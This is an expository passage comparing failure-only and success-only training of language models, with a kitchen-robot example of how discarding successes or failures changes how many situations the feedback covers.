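Comparisons of failure-only and success-only training on language models also use the same problems for both. Zhu et al. and Tang et al. found that learning from failures can improve results on problems outside the training set. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), both kinds of training helped models already good at the type of task, but failure-only training did not noticeably improve models where they were weak. However, the new problems in such tests mostly resemble the training problems, and the two groups of models learn from different answers.

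That last difference can also affect how many situations the feedback covers. Suppose the kitchen robot practises in fifty kitchens and burns itself in five of them. It learns from only five kitchens if its trainer discards the successful trips, but from forty-five if the trainer discards the failures. Early in training, when the robot still burns itself in almost every kitchen, penalties cover more kitchens than rewards. As an agent improves, penalties can therefore end up covering fewer situations than rewards, even though the trainer offered both in the same places. Bates and colleagues' agents didn't have this problem, because they received a score at every step whether or not the network was safe.
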